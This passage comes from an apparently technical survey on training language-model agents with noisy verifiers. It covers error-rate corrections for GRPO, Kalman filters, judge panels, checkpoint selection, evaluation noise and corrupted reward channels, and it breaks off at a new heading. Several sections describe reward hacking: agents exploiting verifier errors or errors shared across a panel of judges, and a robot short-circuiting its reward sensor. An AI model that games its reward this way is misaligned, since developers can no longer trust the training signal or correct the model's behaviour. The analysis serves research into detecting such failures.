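Cai and colleagues recommend the forward correction because it avoids the large scores. But the ratio of difference to standard deviation is the same in both columns, so the forward correction gets no more information from each verdict than the backward correction does. It takes smaller steps, and a lower learning rate would make the backward correction behave in much the same way.

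The same reasoning explains why, when they tested overstated error rates, the backward correction did worse and the forward correction hardly changed. If a developer believes that J is 0.5 when it is 0.7, the backward correction makes every update 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 times as large as it should be. A wrong false negative rate changes only the constant in the forward correction.

Known error rates are more useful when they differ between groups of questions. If J is 0.9 for algebra and 0.3 for geometry, raw rewards give algebra three times the weight of geometry, and a backward correction with separate rates equalizes the weights. Dividing by J also strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, which counteracts the loss of final accuracy that El Mansouri and colleagues proved.

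### Why GRPO cancels the correction

Backward correction makes no difference to GRPO's advantages in the earlier example with eight answers and three acceptances. Standardising the uncorrected rewards gave advantages of +1.29 for accepted answers and −0.77 for rejected ones. The corrected rewards are 1.286 and −0.143, with a mean of 0.393 and a standard deviation of 0.692, so an accepted answer still gets (1.286 − 0.393)/0.692 = +1.29 and a rejected one still gets −0.77.

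Suppose a correction replaces each reward r with a × r + b, where a is positive. Subtracting the mean removes b, and dividing by the standard deviation removes a. A pass/fail reward has only two values, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so every correction that depends only on the verdict has this form.

A correction can therefore work only if it bypasses the standardisation. Cai and colleagues use the corrected score directly as the advantage. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they do not subtract a group average, because subtracting it would turn the weights back into ordinary noisy rewards minus their mean.

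The forward correction also changes what happens when the verifier gives every answer in a group the same verdict. If the verifier rejects all eight answers, ordinary GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction gives each answer a weight of −0.8, which pushes the model away from all of them. If the verifier accepts all eight, each gets a weight of +0.2. These pushes cancel on average, but they could affect how widely a model explores during a real run. An experiment that compares the forward correction with ordinary GRPO therefore tests this change as well as the treatment of errors.

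El Mansouri and colleagues take a different approach. In the GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, they use the backward-corrected reward. Subtracting the group mean removes the false positive rate, so all that remains is a division by J, which is equivalent to giving the reward more weight. For standard GRPO, they also replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate for the true ones:

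estimated true variance = variance of corrected rewards − variance added by the errors

If half the answers are right and the error rates are again 10% and 20%, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.505. Subtracting the 0.255 caused by the errors leaves 0.25, the variance that perfectly scored rewards would have. This estimate is much rougher for a single group. When the verifier accepts seven answers out of eight, the estimate is −0.09. A variance can't be negative, so the algorithm uses a small positive constant instead.

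They tested the method by training Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rewards came either from an exact checker with random errors added or from one of two trained reward models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Source of reward | No correction | Corrected, then standardised as usual | Corrected, with estimated true variance |
|---|---|---|---|
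| Checker with 20% false positives, 10% false negatives | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B reward model | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra implies that the first two columns describe the same algorithm, so the drop from 76.5 to 72.8 is probably variation between runs. They interpret it as evidence that the reward and the variance both need correcting. The 3.7-point drop is larger than any of the gains in the last column, although all three gains are positive.

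The variant without standardisation gave larger gains. With the AceMath reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. With 10% random false positives and 20% false negatives, it raised the same model from 59.8% to 71.0%, above the 65.7% reached with perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation, helping the model generalise. Alternatively, this model may have benefited from a larger weight on the reward, in which case training with perfect rewards would have benefited too. On MATH, a harder set of problems, correction closed only part of the gap. With the same error rates, Qwen3-4B scored 39.5% without correction, 45.2% with it and 52.2% with perfect rewards.

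### Appeals and the results in mathematics

Cai and colleagues estimate the false negative rate during training with a system of appeals. A rule-based checker supplies the rewards, and a small language model called TinyV rechecks a random 10% of the rejected answers. Dividing the number of overturned rejections by 10% gives an estimate of all the false negatives, and

false negative rate = estimated false negatives / (estimated false negatives + accepted answers)

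This estimate treats every accepted answer as right, which is roughly true of rule-based checkers. For example, if the checker accepts 500 answers, and TinyV checks a tenth of the rejections and overturns 12, there are about 120 false negatives in total, so the false negative rate is 120/620, or 19%. The algorithm averages the estimate over recent steps because the rate changes as the model learns.

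When TinyV accepts a wrong answer that the checker rejected, the estimate counts it as a false negative. Suppose a model gives 300 right answers and 700 wrong ones, and the checker rejects 30 of the right answers and all the wrong ones. The true false negative rate is 10%. If TinyV overturns all 30 mistaken rejections but also accepts 70 (10%) of the wrong answers, the estimate is 100/370, or 27%.

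The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with one attempt per question.

| Model | Before training | Rule-based reward | Reward with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

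The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rule-based reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the 2.1-point gain came from two small sets of AIME competition problems, and scores on MATH-500 and one other benchmark fell slightly. Given eight attempts at each question, two of the four models did no better with the correction than without it.

Appeals without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models. Overturning mistaken rejections should have helped if TinyV's decisions were reliable, so its estimates of the false negative rate may well have been too high. Overestimates would not have hurt the forward correction, which uses the rate only as a constant, but they make it harder to attribute the gains to accurate knowledge of the errors. The gains could also have come from the change from standardised advantages to fixed weights.

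A test in which error rates depended on answer format raises the same doubt. Cai and colleagues set the false positive rate at 20% and the false negative rate at 5% for ordinary formats and 45% for risky ones, such as decimals or answers without the required box. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction. They conclude that both methods are robust even when the errors violate the methods' assumptions.

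The 17.6% is surprising because it is lower than the model's 20.3% before training. J was 0.75 for ordinary formats and 0.35 for risky ones, and in Rad and colleagues' experiment a model still improved at J = 0.3. In another of Cai and colleagues' tests, random noise lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60.7% to 50.0%, while both corrections kept it near 61%. The theory predicts slower learning at these error rates, not lower scores. The uncorrected runs may have been unstable for some other reason that switching to fixed weights happened to fix.

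### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rates but found no consistent benefit. They tested it and four other modifications of GRPO on their mathematics questions, half of which had wrong answer keys. None of the five beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct keys.

The forward correction also failed on the faulty database questions from BIRD. Models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected questions, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points for ordinary GRPO. GPT-OSS-120B did clearly worse with the correction than without it. An implementation that standardised the weights within each group would also have shown no benefit, but it would be very unlikely to make this model worse except by chance.

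The correction fails when answer keys are wrong because it applies the same formula to every question. If half the keys are wrong, the checker rejects right answers on half the questions, so the overall false negative rate is about 50%. The forward correction then gives +0.5 to accepted answers and −0.5 to rejected ones, so on a question with a wrong key, the right answer always gets −0.5 and the wrong answer in the key gets +0.5. Changing the estimated rate doesn't help, since an accepted answer always gets a higher weight than a rejected one.

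Separate error rates for each question would help only partly. In the earlier example of a wrong key, the false positive rate was 0.4 and J was −0.4. The backward correction gives the answer in the key a reward of (1 − 0.4)/(−0.4) = −1.5 and every other answer a reward of (0 − 0.4)/(−0.4) = +1. This rewards the right answer, but also every wrong answer except the one in the key. A developer who knew these rates would also know that the key was wrong and could replace it.

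The experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest:

| Experiment | How errors arise | Is J positive on every question? | Effect of the forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, random noise | New draw for each answer | Yes | Close to training with perfect rewards |
| Cai and colleagues, format-dependent noise | Fixed for identical text, new draw for any change | Yes | +14.3 points |
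| Cai and colleagues, rule-based checker | Repeated for the same format | Negative values unlikely | +1.4 to +2.4 points |
| Zhu and Kang, half the keys wrong | Repeated for the same question | No | No consistent gain |
| Zhu and Kang, BIRD | Repeated for the same question | Probably not | No consistent gain |

The format-dependent test was milder than a wrong answer key, which accepts the same wrong answer however the model words its solution. Cai and colleagues decided each error with a hash, a number computed from the solution's exact text. Rewording a solution could therefore change whether it was misgraded, so no wrong answer could earn the reward reliably.

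Cai and colleagues also derive the bias that remains when their assumptions fail. It equals the covariance, among answers with the same true reward, between the correction's weight and the direction of the update. The covariance is zero if the verifier's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. It is large for the verifier that accepted every answer containing "python", because among wrong answers the verdict depended entirely on their style. Cai and colleagues advise combining the correction with a better verifier in such cases.

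### Agents scored from a screenshot

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) also uses the backward correction to train UI-TARS, an open agent that operates a computer by clicking and typing. The rewards came from a vision-language model, which judged whether the agent had completed the task from the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers wrote 7,560 tasks for macOS, Windows and Linux, and set aside a third to measure the judge's error rates on each system.

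They trained with PPO, using either one model for all three systems or a separate model for each. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on three outside benchmarks.

| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 33.1 | 28.3 |
| One model, raw reward | 12.9 | 38.3 | 38.5 |
| One model, corrected reward | 14.4 | 40.3 | 39.9 |
| Separate models, raw reward | 14.9 | 35.7 | 41.8 |
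| Separate models, corrected reward | 20.3 | 44.2 | 43.2 |

The correction helped in all six comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points with one model and 5.1 with separate models. The mathematics suggests that the single model should gain more, because it learns from three systems with different error rates and the correction can rebalance them. Each separate model has one pair of error rates, so the correction only shifts and stretches its rewards. Stretching can still matter, for example by changing the size of PPO's updates, but the table does not show variation between runs, so chance may also explain part of the difference.

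Raw rewards from the judge accounted for more than half of the total improvement with separate models, and for nearly all of it on OSWorld. (Sumyk and Kosovan's conclusion says that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but their results show a gain of at least 10 points.) Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the error rates may change as the agent improves and reaches screens that were rare in the calibration tasks. Superficial visual cues can also mislead the judge, and a correction based on average error rates would not stop an agent from exploiting them.

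### Flipped human preferences

Human feedback often takes the form of comparisons. A person reads two responses, A and B, and picks the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. The model gives each response a score, and its loss on a comparison is

loss if the label prefers A = −log σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the label prefers B, the two scores change places.

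Suppose that a share e of the labels are flipped at random. A flip is equally likely in either direction, so both error rates equal e and J is 1 − 2e. Applying Wang and colleagues' two-value formula to the loss instead of the reward gives

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss with the label as given − e × loss with the label flipped] / (1 − 2e)

To check the average, let L be the loss with the true label and M the loss with the opposite label. The bracket equals (1 − e)L − eM when the label is correct, which has probability 1 − e, and (1 − e)M − eL when the label is flipped, which has probability e. The M terms cancel in the average, leaving [(1 − e)² − e²] × L = (1 − 2e) × L, and dividing by 1 − 2e gives L. With 20% of labels flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss with the given label minus 0.33 times the loss with that label reversed.

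This correction changes what the reward model learns, and GRPO's standardisation plays no part because the correction is applied while the reward model is being trained. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, but 20% of the labels are flipped. An uncorrected reward model settles where σ(score of A − score of B) = 0.8, a difference of 1.39. The difference should be much larger, because the true preference is unanimous. The uncorrected model still ranks A above B, but it understates how much better A is.

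A drawback is that the corrected loss can fall without limit. For a single comparison with e = 0.2, as the score difference widens in favour of the labelled response, the loss for the given label approaches 0 and the loss for the reversed label keeps growing. The corrected loss subtracts a third of the reversed-label loss, so a flexible model can keep lowering the corrected loss by making its scores more extreme. Many labels for the same pair would prevent this because some would favour the other response, but developers often collect only one.

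An alternative is to include the flips in the model's prediction:

probability that the label prefers A = (1 − e) × σ(score of A − score of B) + e × σ(score of B − score of A)

If the loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, it cannot fall below −log(1 − e), which is 0.22 when e is 0.2. A label that strongly contradicts the scores has little influence on training, because the formula allows for a 20% chance that the label was flipped.

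Both formulas assume that every comparison has the same chance of being flipped. People are more likely to disagree or make mistakes when two responses are close in quality, so a single rate overcorrects the easy comparisons and undercorrects the hard ones. If raters consistently favour longer responses, the corrected reward model will still learn this bias.

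## Can filtering separate true progress from sensor error?

The corrections in the last section work only if someone first measures the verifier's error rates. A developer who lacks those rates can still use a filter, a procedure that combines many readings, as engineers do with any noisy instrument. Filters work well against random noise, but they cannot separate a lasting error in the sensor from a real change in the agent.

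Suppose a team tests an agent at regular intervals during training. Each result has three parts:

reading = true skill + sensor bias + random noise

Skill is the average true reward the agent would earn on the test. The noise averages zero and takes a new value at every check. The bias persists from one check to the next, though it may change slowly. For example, a checker that accepts a certain kind of wrong answer adds roughly the same number of points each time until the agent starts writing more of those answers.

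### Three filters

A moving average is the mean of the last n readings. It divides the variance of the noise by n, but the older readings describe an agent that has since changed.

An exponential average needs only the previous estimate m and the new reading z:

new estimate = m + a × (z − m)

The weight a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With a = 0.2, the newest reading makes up 20% of the estimate, the one before it 16%, and the one before that 12.8%.

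The Kalman filter, which dates from 1960, has the same form but calculates the weight. It needs two assumptions: the variance D of the change in skill between checks, and the variance N of the noise in each reading. It also keeps a figure P for the variance of its own error. Each check then takes four steps:

- uncertainty before the reading: P′ = P + D
- weight of the new reading, or gain: K = P′ / (P′ + N)
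- new estimate: m + K × (z − m)
- new uncertainty: P = (1 − K) × P′

The gain is high when the old estimate is unreliable and low when the readings are noisy.

Suppose that skill drifts with a variance of 1 per check and the noise has a variance of 16, so a single reading is typically off by 4 points. If the team takes the first reading as its starting estimate, the next three gains are 0.52, 0.37 and 0.30. The gain then levels off at about 0.22. Xia and Li (2025), in *K-Score*, give the formula for the final uncertainty, which in this notation is

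P = (√(D² + 4DN) − D) / 2 = (√65 − 1) / 2 ≈ 3.53

The standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.9 points, so the filter has more than halved the error. But it also responds slowly to real changes. If skill suddenly jumps by 10 points, the estimate will have risen by an average of 2.2 points after the first new reading and 7.1 after the fifth. Each reading leaves 78% of the remaining gap, so after five readings about 29% of the jump is still missing (0.78⁵ ≈ 0.29).

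| How the team combines readings | Typical error in points | Share of a jump still missing after five checks |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading only | 4.0 | 0% |
| Mean of the last 7 | 2.0 | 29% |
| Mean of the last 20 | 2.6 | 75% |
| Exponential average, a = 0.5 | 2.4 | 3% |
| Exponential average, a = 0.05 | 3.1 | 77% |
| Kalman filter, steady gain of 0.22 | 1.9 | 29% |

The plain mean of seven readings does almost as well as the Kalman filter. Heavier smoothing makes the estimate worse, because the agent's skill has changed by the time the noise averages out.

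The Kalman filter's advantage also depends on setting the two variances correctly. If a team sets D to 0.04 when the correct value is 1, the gain is about 0.05. The filter then calculates its error as 0.9 points, but the actual error is about 3.1.

### When the bias grows

Now suppose skill stays at 50 while the sensor's bias grows by one point per check. This can happen when an agent learns to exploit its verifier, as in the experiments where the false positive rate climbed during training. After 20 checks, the readings average 70. The Kalman estimate has risen steadily to an average of 66.5, which is 16.5 points too high.

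The filter still estimates its error at 1.9 points, because P depends on D, N and the number of readings, but not on their values. *Kalman Temporal Differences* (Geist and Pietquin, 2014) lists the assumptions behind the method: both kinds of noise average zero, are independent from one step to the next, and have known variances. A growing bias violates the first two.

A team might notice that each reading came in above the previous estimate, by 4.5 points on average, but it couldn't attribute this to sensor error from the pattern alone, because real progress of one point per check would produce the same pattern. If the team added a steady upward trend to the model, the lag would disappear and the estimate would move closer to the readings but further from the truth.

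### Why no filter can separate skill from bias

This failure has nothing to do with the choice of filter. Consider two histories:

| Check | History A: skill and bias | History B: skill and bias | Reading without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 60 and 0 | 50 and 10 | 60 |
| 20 | 70 and 0 | 50 and 20 | 70 |

If we take any history of skill and bias, and at each check add an amount h to the skill and subtract it from the bias, their sum doesn't change, even if h varies between checks. With the same noise, every reading is therefore identical in the two histories. A filter calculates its estimate from the readings, so it must give the same estimate for both. For example, if the true skill at check 20 is 70 in one history and 50 in the other, any single estimate is wrong by at least 10 points in one of them. More readings don't help, because they are also the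 same in both histories.

Separating skill from bias requires an assumption or a second source of information. If the bias is constant, for example, changes in the readings reveal changes in skill, although the level remains unknown. A team could also have the Kalman filter track skill and bias as two hidden quantities, assuming that skill drifts with a variance of 1 per check and bias with a variance of 0.25. The filter would then attribute 80% of every rise to skill and 20% to bias, in both history A and history B. The 80% depends only on the assumed variances, 1/(1 + 0.25). The filter's uncertainty about the split would keep growing, to a standard deviation of about 4.5 points after 100 checks, which would at least show that the split is unreliable.

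Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the scores from a panel of judges cannot reveal an error that all the judges share equally. If every judge overrates answers with bullet points by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of accurate judges in a world where bullet points really make answers better. The judges' disagreements are also identical, so telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as an audit.

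### Filters inside the learning algorithm

Geist and Pietquin use the Kalman filter to learn values, meaning the total reward an agent can expect from each situation, with later rewards counting for less. The filter's hidden quantities are the parameters of the value estimate, and its readings are the rewards. Each reward should equal the drop in value from one situation to the next:

predicted reward = value now − γ × value next

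Here γ is the discount on later reward. Suppose the agent values its current situation at 10 and the next one at 8, and γ is 0.9. The predicted reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. If the actual reward is 4.8, the filter adjusts the values to account for the extra 2, applying most of the correction to the less certain value. With variances of 4 for the first value, 1 for the second and 1 for the noise, it raises the first value by 1.4 and lowers the second by 0.3.

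The Kalman temporal differences method averages out independent reward noise and can follow values that drift, but it keeps any constant bias. In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, a sensor that adds 0.2 to every reward eventually raises every value by 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The predictions then match the biased rewards, so no prediction error remains to reveal the bias. Geist and Pietquin show that the basic version gives biased values when the environment is random, because the errors at successive steps are then correlated, and they derive an extended version to handle this.

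The full filter stores a covariance for every pair of parameters, so a thousand parameters require a million entries. This is infeasible for a language model, so recent methods for these models filter a single number, usually the baseline that the algorithm subtracts from the reward.

*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) keeps a running success rate for each question instead of sampling a group of answers. The rate is an exponential average that discounts old results more heavily the more the model has changed since it last saw the question. The method subtracts the rate computed before the current answer from that answer's reward, which keeps the gradient correct on average. With Qwen3-8B, it beat GRPO by an average of 3.4 points on five hard mathematics benchmarks. The method also changed how the algorithm scales advantages and picks questions, so the filter may account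 for only part of the gain.

The running rate averages out random variation between answers, but it tracks the observed success rate, not the true one. The method favours questions with a success rate near 50%, sampling each in proportion to √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the running rate. With a perfect verifier, a question that the model always gets right has a weight of 0.05. If the verifier rejects 20% of right answers, v settles at 0.8 and the weight rises to 0.45, so the model would practise nine times as often on a question it has already mastered.

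*Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces GRPO's group mean with a Kalman estimate that restarts for every question. On hard problems from OpenMath, a mathematics dataset, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 51.9% with this method and 34.0% with ordinary GRPO. Filtering can hardly explain such a large gain. The filter's drift variance is set to a thousandth of the noise variance, so over a group of 12 answers its estimate is almost an ordinary mean. If it starts without a prior estimate, the twelfth reward gets a weight of 8.7%, compared with 8.3% in an ordinary mean.

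The new method makes a larger change to the denominator, dividing by the filter's uncertainty where GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. By the method's formula, the uncertainty is about 0.03 at the end of a group, while the standard deviation is 0.5 when half the answers are right. The resulting advantages are much larger and make the KL penalty weaker by comparison, which may explain some of the gain. The experiments also used only one random seed.

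In *K-Score*, Xia and Li filtered the rewards of small control tasks. With filtering, PPO needed 77 episodes instead of 306 to solve CartPole, and 750 instead of 991 to land a simulated spacecraft. They chose the filter's variances by grid search, and the results don't change smoothly with those settings. CartPole took 69, 170 and 98 episodes at drift variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Much of this difference is probably variation between runs.

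A baseline can also come from a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, treat the critic and the group mean as two noisy estimates of the same value. A Kalman filter would weight them by their error variances, but those depend on the true value, which nobody knows. Pan and colleagues found that a simpler question does have an answer. They calculate

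explained variance = 1 − (variance of reward − critic's prediction) / (variance of reward)

The critic is the better baseline when this is positive, and the group mean is better otherwise. The method chooses between them at each step. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it solved 60% of tasks, compared with 31% for PPO with its critic and 16% for GRPO.

The switch guards against a bad critic but not a bad verifier. A critic that learned to predict exactly which wrong answers the verifier accepts would have high explained variance. None of these methods would fix the "python" verifier from earlier, because they filter the baseline and leave the false rewards in place.

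*Online Causal Kalman Filtering for Stable and Effective Policy Optimization* (2026) applies a Kalman filter to the ratios of each token's new probability to its old one, which GRPO uses for clipping, rather than to the reward. It reports higher average scores than GRPO on mathematics benchmarks. Smoothing the ratios makes the updates steadier without making the rewards more accurate.

### Several judges instead of several readings

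Averaging can also run across judges. Suppose n judges score the same answer, each with an error variance of σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their mean has variance

σ² × (1/n + (n − 1)/n × ρ)

If the judges' errors are independent (ρ = 0), averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If ρ = 0.5, five judges cut it only to 60%, the same reduction as 1.7 independent judges would give, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. In Afrin and Shihab's tests of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole panel.

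Teams often treat agreement among judges as a sign of reliability. It only shows that the judges' individual errors are small. Compare two panels of five:

| | Variance of shared error | Variance of each judge's own error | Average disagreement | Error variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Panel B | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Panel A's judges agree ten times as closely as the other panel's, but their average score has twice the error variance. An agent can also exploit the error Panel A's judges share, because the same trick works on all of them.

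Afrin and Shihab tested how well five judges could pick a right answer from a very small model's 32 attempts at each school mathematics problem. The best single judge picked a right answer for 7.5% of the 120 test problems, and using the plain mean of all five judges' scores raised this to 10.0%. A perfect judge would have reached 36.7%. Other ways of combining the scores, such as taking the lowest or penalising disagreement, did not clearly beat the plain mean. The panel helped less with picking right answers than with estimating the quality of the chosen ones, which it overstated much less than single judges did.

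In training, panels of reward models or judges delay reward hacking but do not end it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles of reward models worked better than single ones, and worked best when their members were pre-trained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted because all the members made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same outcome with several language models as judges. The reward curve was smoother than with one judge, but late in training the panel's scores kept rising while true accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

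### Dropping suspect samples

A developer can try to find and discard the wrong scores instead of averaging out errors. How well this works depends on what makes a score look suspect.

Rerunning tests and discarding those with inconsistent results removes random errors but keeps every error that repeats.

Discarding questions whose label differs from the model's most common answer can remove some wrong labels. It also removes hard questions on which the label is right and the model is wrong, and it keeps the most harmful wrong labels, those that match the model's own mistakes. All the wrong labels in Shao and colleagues' experiment matched the model's mistakes, so this filter would have kept them.

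A rule that discards rare successes can also discard real progress. Suppose a model gets a question right 2% of the time, and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones. The verifier then accepts 1.6% of all answers correctly and 9.8% by mistake, so 86% of the accepted answers are wrong. Discarding all the accepted answers would remove mostly errors, but it would also remove the only right answers the model could have learned from.

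*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) offers a more refined measure for reward models. It estimates how far the reward model's parameters would have to move before an answer's advantage changed sign:

distance ≈ size of the advantage / size of its gradient with respect to those parameters

A short distance means that a slightly different reward model would have led training to discourage an answer it now encourages, or the reverse. Checking the distance can catch scores that the training data barely determines. But if the reward model gives an exploit a very high score, the exploit's advantage is large and its distance may be too, so it can look more trustworthy than an ordinary answer.

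Filters designed for other purposes can also interact with verifier errors. DAPO, the GRPO variant mentioned earlier, can discard groups in which all the answers got the same score, since these give the model nothing to learn from. If a model gets all eight answers to a question right, a perfect verifier accepts them all and the filter discards the group. A verifier that rejects 20% of right answers accepts all eight 17% of the time (0.8⁸). The filter keeps the other 83% of these groups, in which every difference in reward comes from verifier error.

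### Choosing the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from some point in training. As with the ten equally good models earlier, the checkpoint with the highest test score tends to look better than it is. The overstatement grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Number of candidates | Average overstatement, equally good candidates | Upper limit on the average |
|---|---|---|
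| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

The figures are in standard deviations of the noise. The middle column assumes independent, normally distributed errors. The last column is a limit from Afrin and Shihab, √(2 × ln(number of candidates)). This limit also holds when the candidates differ in quality or their errors are related, as long as large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution.

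Comparing methods by their best scores instead of their final scores can change which one appears to win. Plesner and colleagues trained GLM4 9B, a second open model, on the Python problems described earlier. Training with 10% of groups flipped gave a best score half a point lower than clean training (0.900 against 0.905) but a final score 1.1 points higher (0.895 against 0.884). Evaluating one method more often than another also distorts a comparison of best scores. If each score has a standard deviation of one point, checking 26 checkpoints instead of 13 raises the expected best score by about 0.3 points with no change in the model.

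The problem also affects the comparison in *EVPO*, which reports each run's best validation score. On mathematics, the new method scored 41.6% and its closest rival 38.5%. The validation set had 32 questions, each attempted 16 times, so the lead is equivalent to about one question.

Retesting the winner on new questions corrects its score but does not undo a bad choice. Smoothing the scores before choosing makes a bad choice less likely. *Signal and Noise* (2025) averages the scores of a run's last few checkpoints before comparing runs. If four scores have independent errors, their mean has half the noise of a single score. The average describes the training recipe better than the peak score does, but it is not the score of any model a developer could release.

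### How noisy are language-model results?

Even a fixed model gets different scores on the same test, because it samples its answers at random. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics benchmarks and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The noise was worst on small sets such as AIME 2024, where each of the 30 questions is worth 3.3 points.

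Averaging more attempts per question reduces this noise considerably. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 attempts per question and retested fixed checkpoints with three random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME 2024 and at most 0.8 on a set of 83 competition problems. This is roughly as expected, because averaging 32 independent attempts divides the noise by √32 ≈ 5.7.

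Larger question sets need fewer repeats, but their scores are still noisy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives figures from the development of Olmo 3, an open language model. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs of the same model. The developers ran LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, ten times per model to get stable results. Batch size and how the software divides a model across processors also affected scores.

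Training also adds variation, because two runs of the same recipe differ if they start from different random seeds or see the data in a different order. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated an identical recipe with new seeds and found that the variance from training was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers usually quote. The total variance is then three times the quoted one, so error bars should be about 1.7 times as wide. *SD-Search* (2026), which trained agents to answer questions with a search engine, found standard deviations between seeds of 0.6 to 1.0 points on test sets with over 3,000 questions, and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test set with 125.

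Variance between seeds comes from both evaluation noise and real differences between the trained agents, and the balance depends on what researchers measure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separated the two sources for small agents in simulated grid worlds. Evaluation noise made up 16% of the variance in final scores for agents with a memory network and 37% for agents without one. For a measure of how quickly the agents without memory learned, it made up 75% of the variance, because these agents all learned at nearly the same speed.

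Many of the gains in this field are only two or three points. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, a two-point difference is twice its standard error with two runs of each method. If the standard deviation is two points, the same ratio takes eight runs of each method, and most of the experiments described so far used fewer.

Repeated runs on the same 30 questions also can't correct for the choice of questions, since a model may happen to be better at those 30 than at mathematics in general. If its success rates on different questions have a standard deviation of 40 points, its average on a random set of 30 will typically differ from its general ability by about 40/√30 ≈ 7 points. Only new questions can reduce this error, because every attempt and every seed shares it.

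## What extra evidence exposes a biased reward signal?

A filter cannot distinguish an agent that has improved from a sensor that now scores the same work higher, because both produce the same readings. Distinguishing them requires other information, such as trusted scores for some outputs, or a known relation between two verdicts that would hold if the verifier were accurate.

### Why the observed reward is not enough

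Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the problem in formal terms. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent's actions move it between states and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. They then add a corruption function C, which can differ from state to state:

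observed reward in state s = Cₛ(true reward in state s)

A corrupt state gives the same wrong reading on every visit, so revisiting it does not expose the error. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reads 1 whatever the true reward is. The paper measures an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment and its corruption.

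Their "no free lunch" theorem covers an agent that can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Whatever the agent does, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes to keep every reading the same. Suppose the robot reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. In one world both readings are right, and in the mirror world the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. A robot that stays in the shower gets 1 per step in one world and 0 in the other, while a robot that splits its time evenly averages 1/2 in both. No robot can guarantee an average above 1/2, because its rewards in the two worlds always add up to 1 per step.

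Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the theorem allows any relation between observed and true reward. Their next result is more worrying because it holds in an easier setting. At most q states are corrupt, the agent can reach every state and stay there, and at least half of the states open to corruption have a true reward of 0.5 or more. For any q above 1, they still construct sets of environments in which an agent can lose almost all the possible reward. With 100 states open to corruption, the loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1.

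A biased reward signal can mislead even an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence and tries to maximise the true reward. After exploring, the agent normally settles on the state that seems best. But another possible environment would produce exactly the same observed rewards, and there the chosen state is worth almost nothing.

### Learning about one state from another

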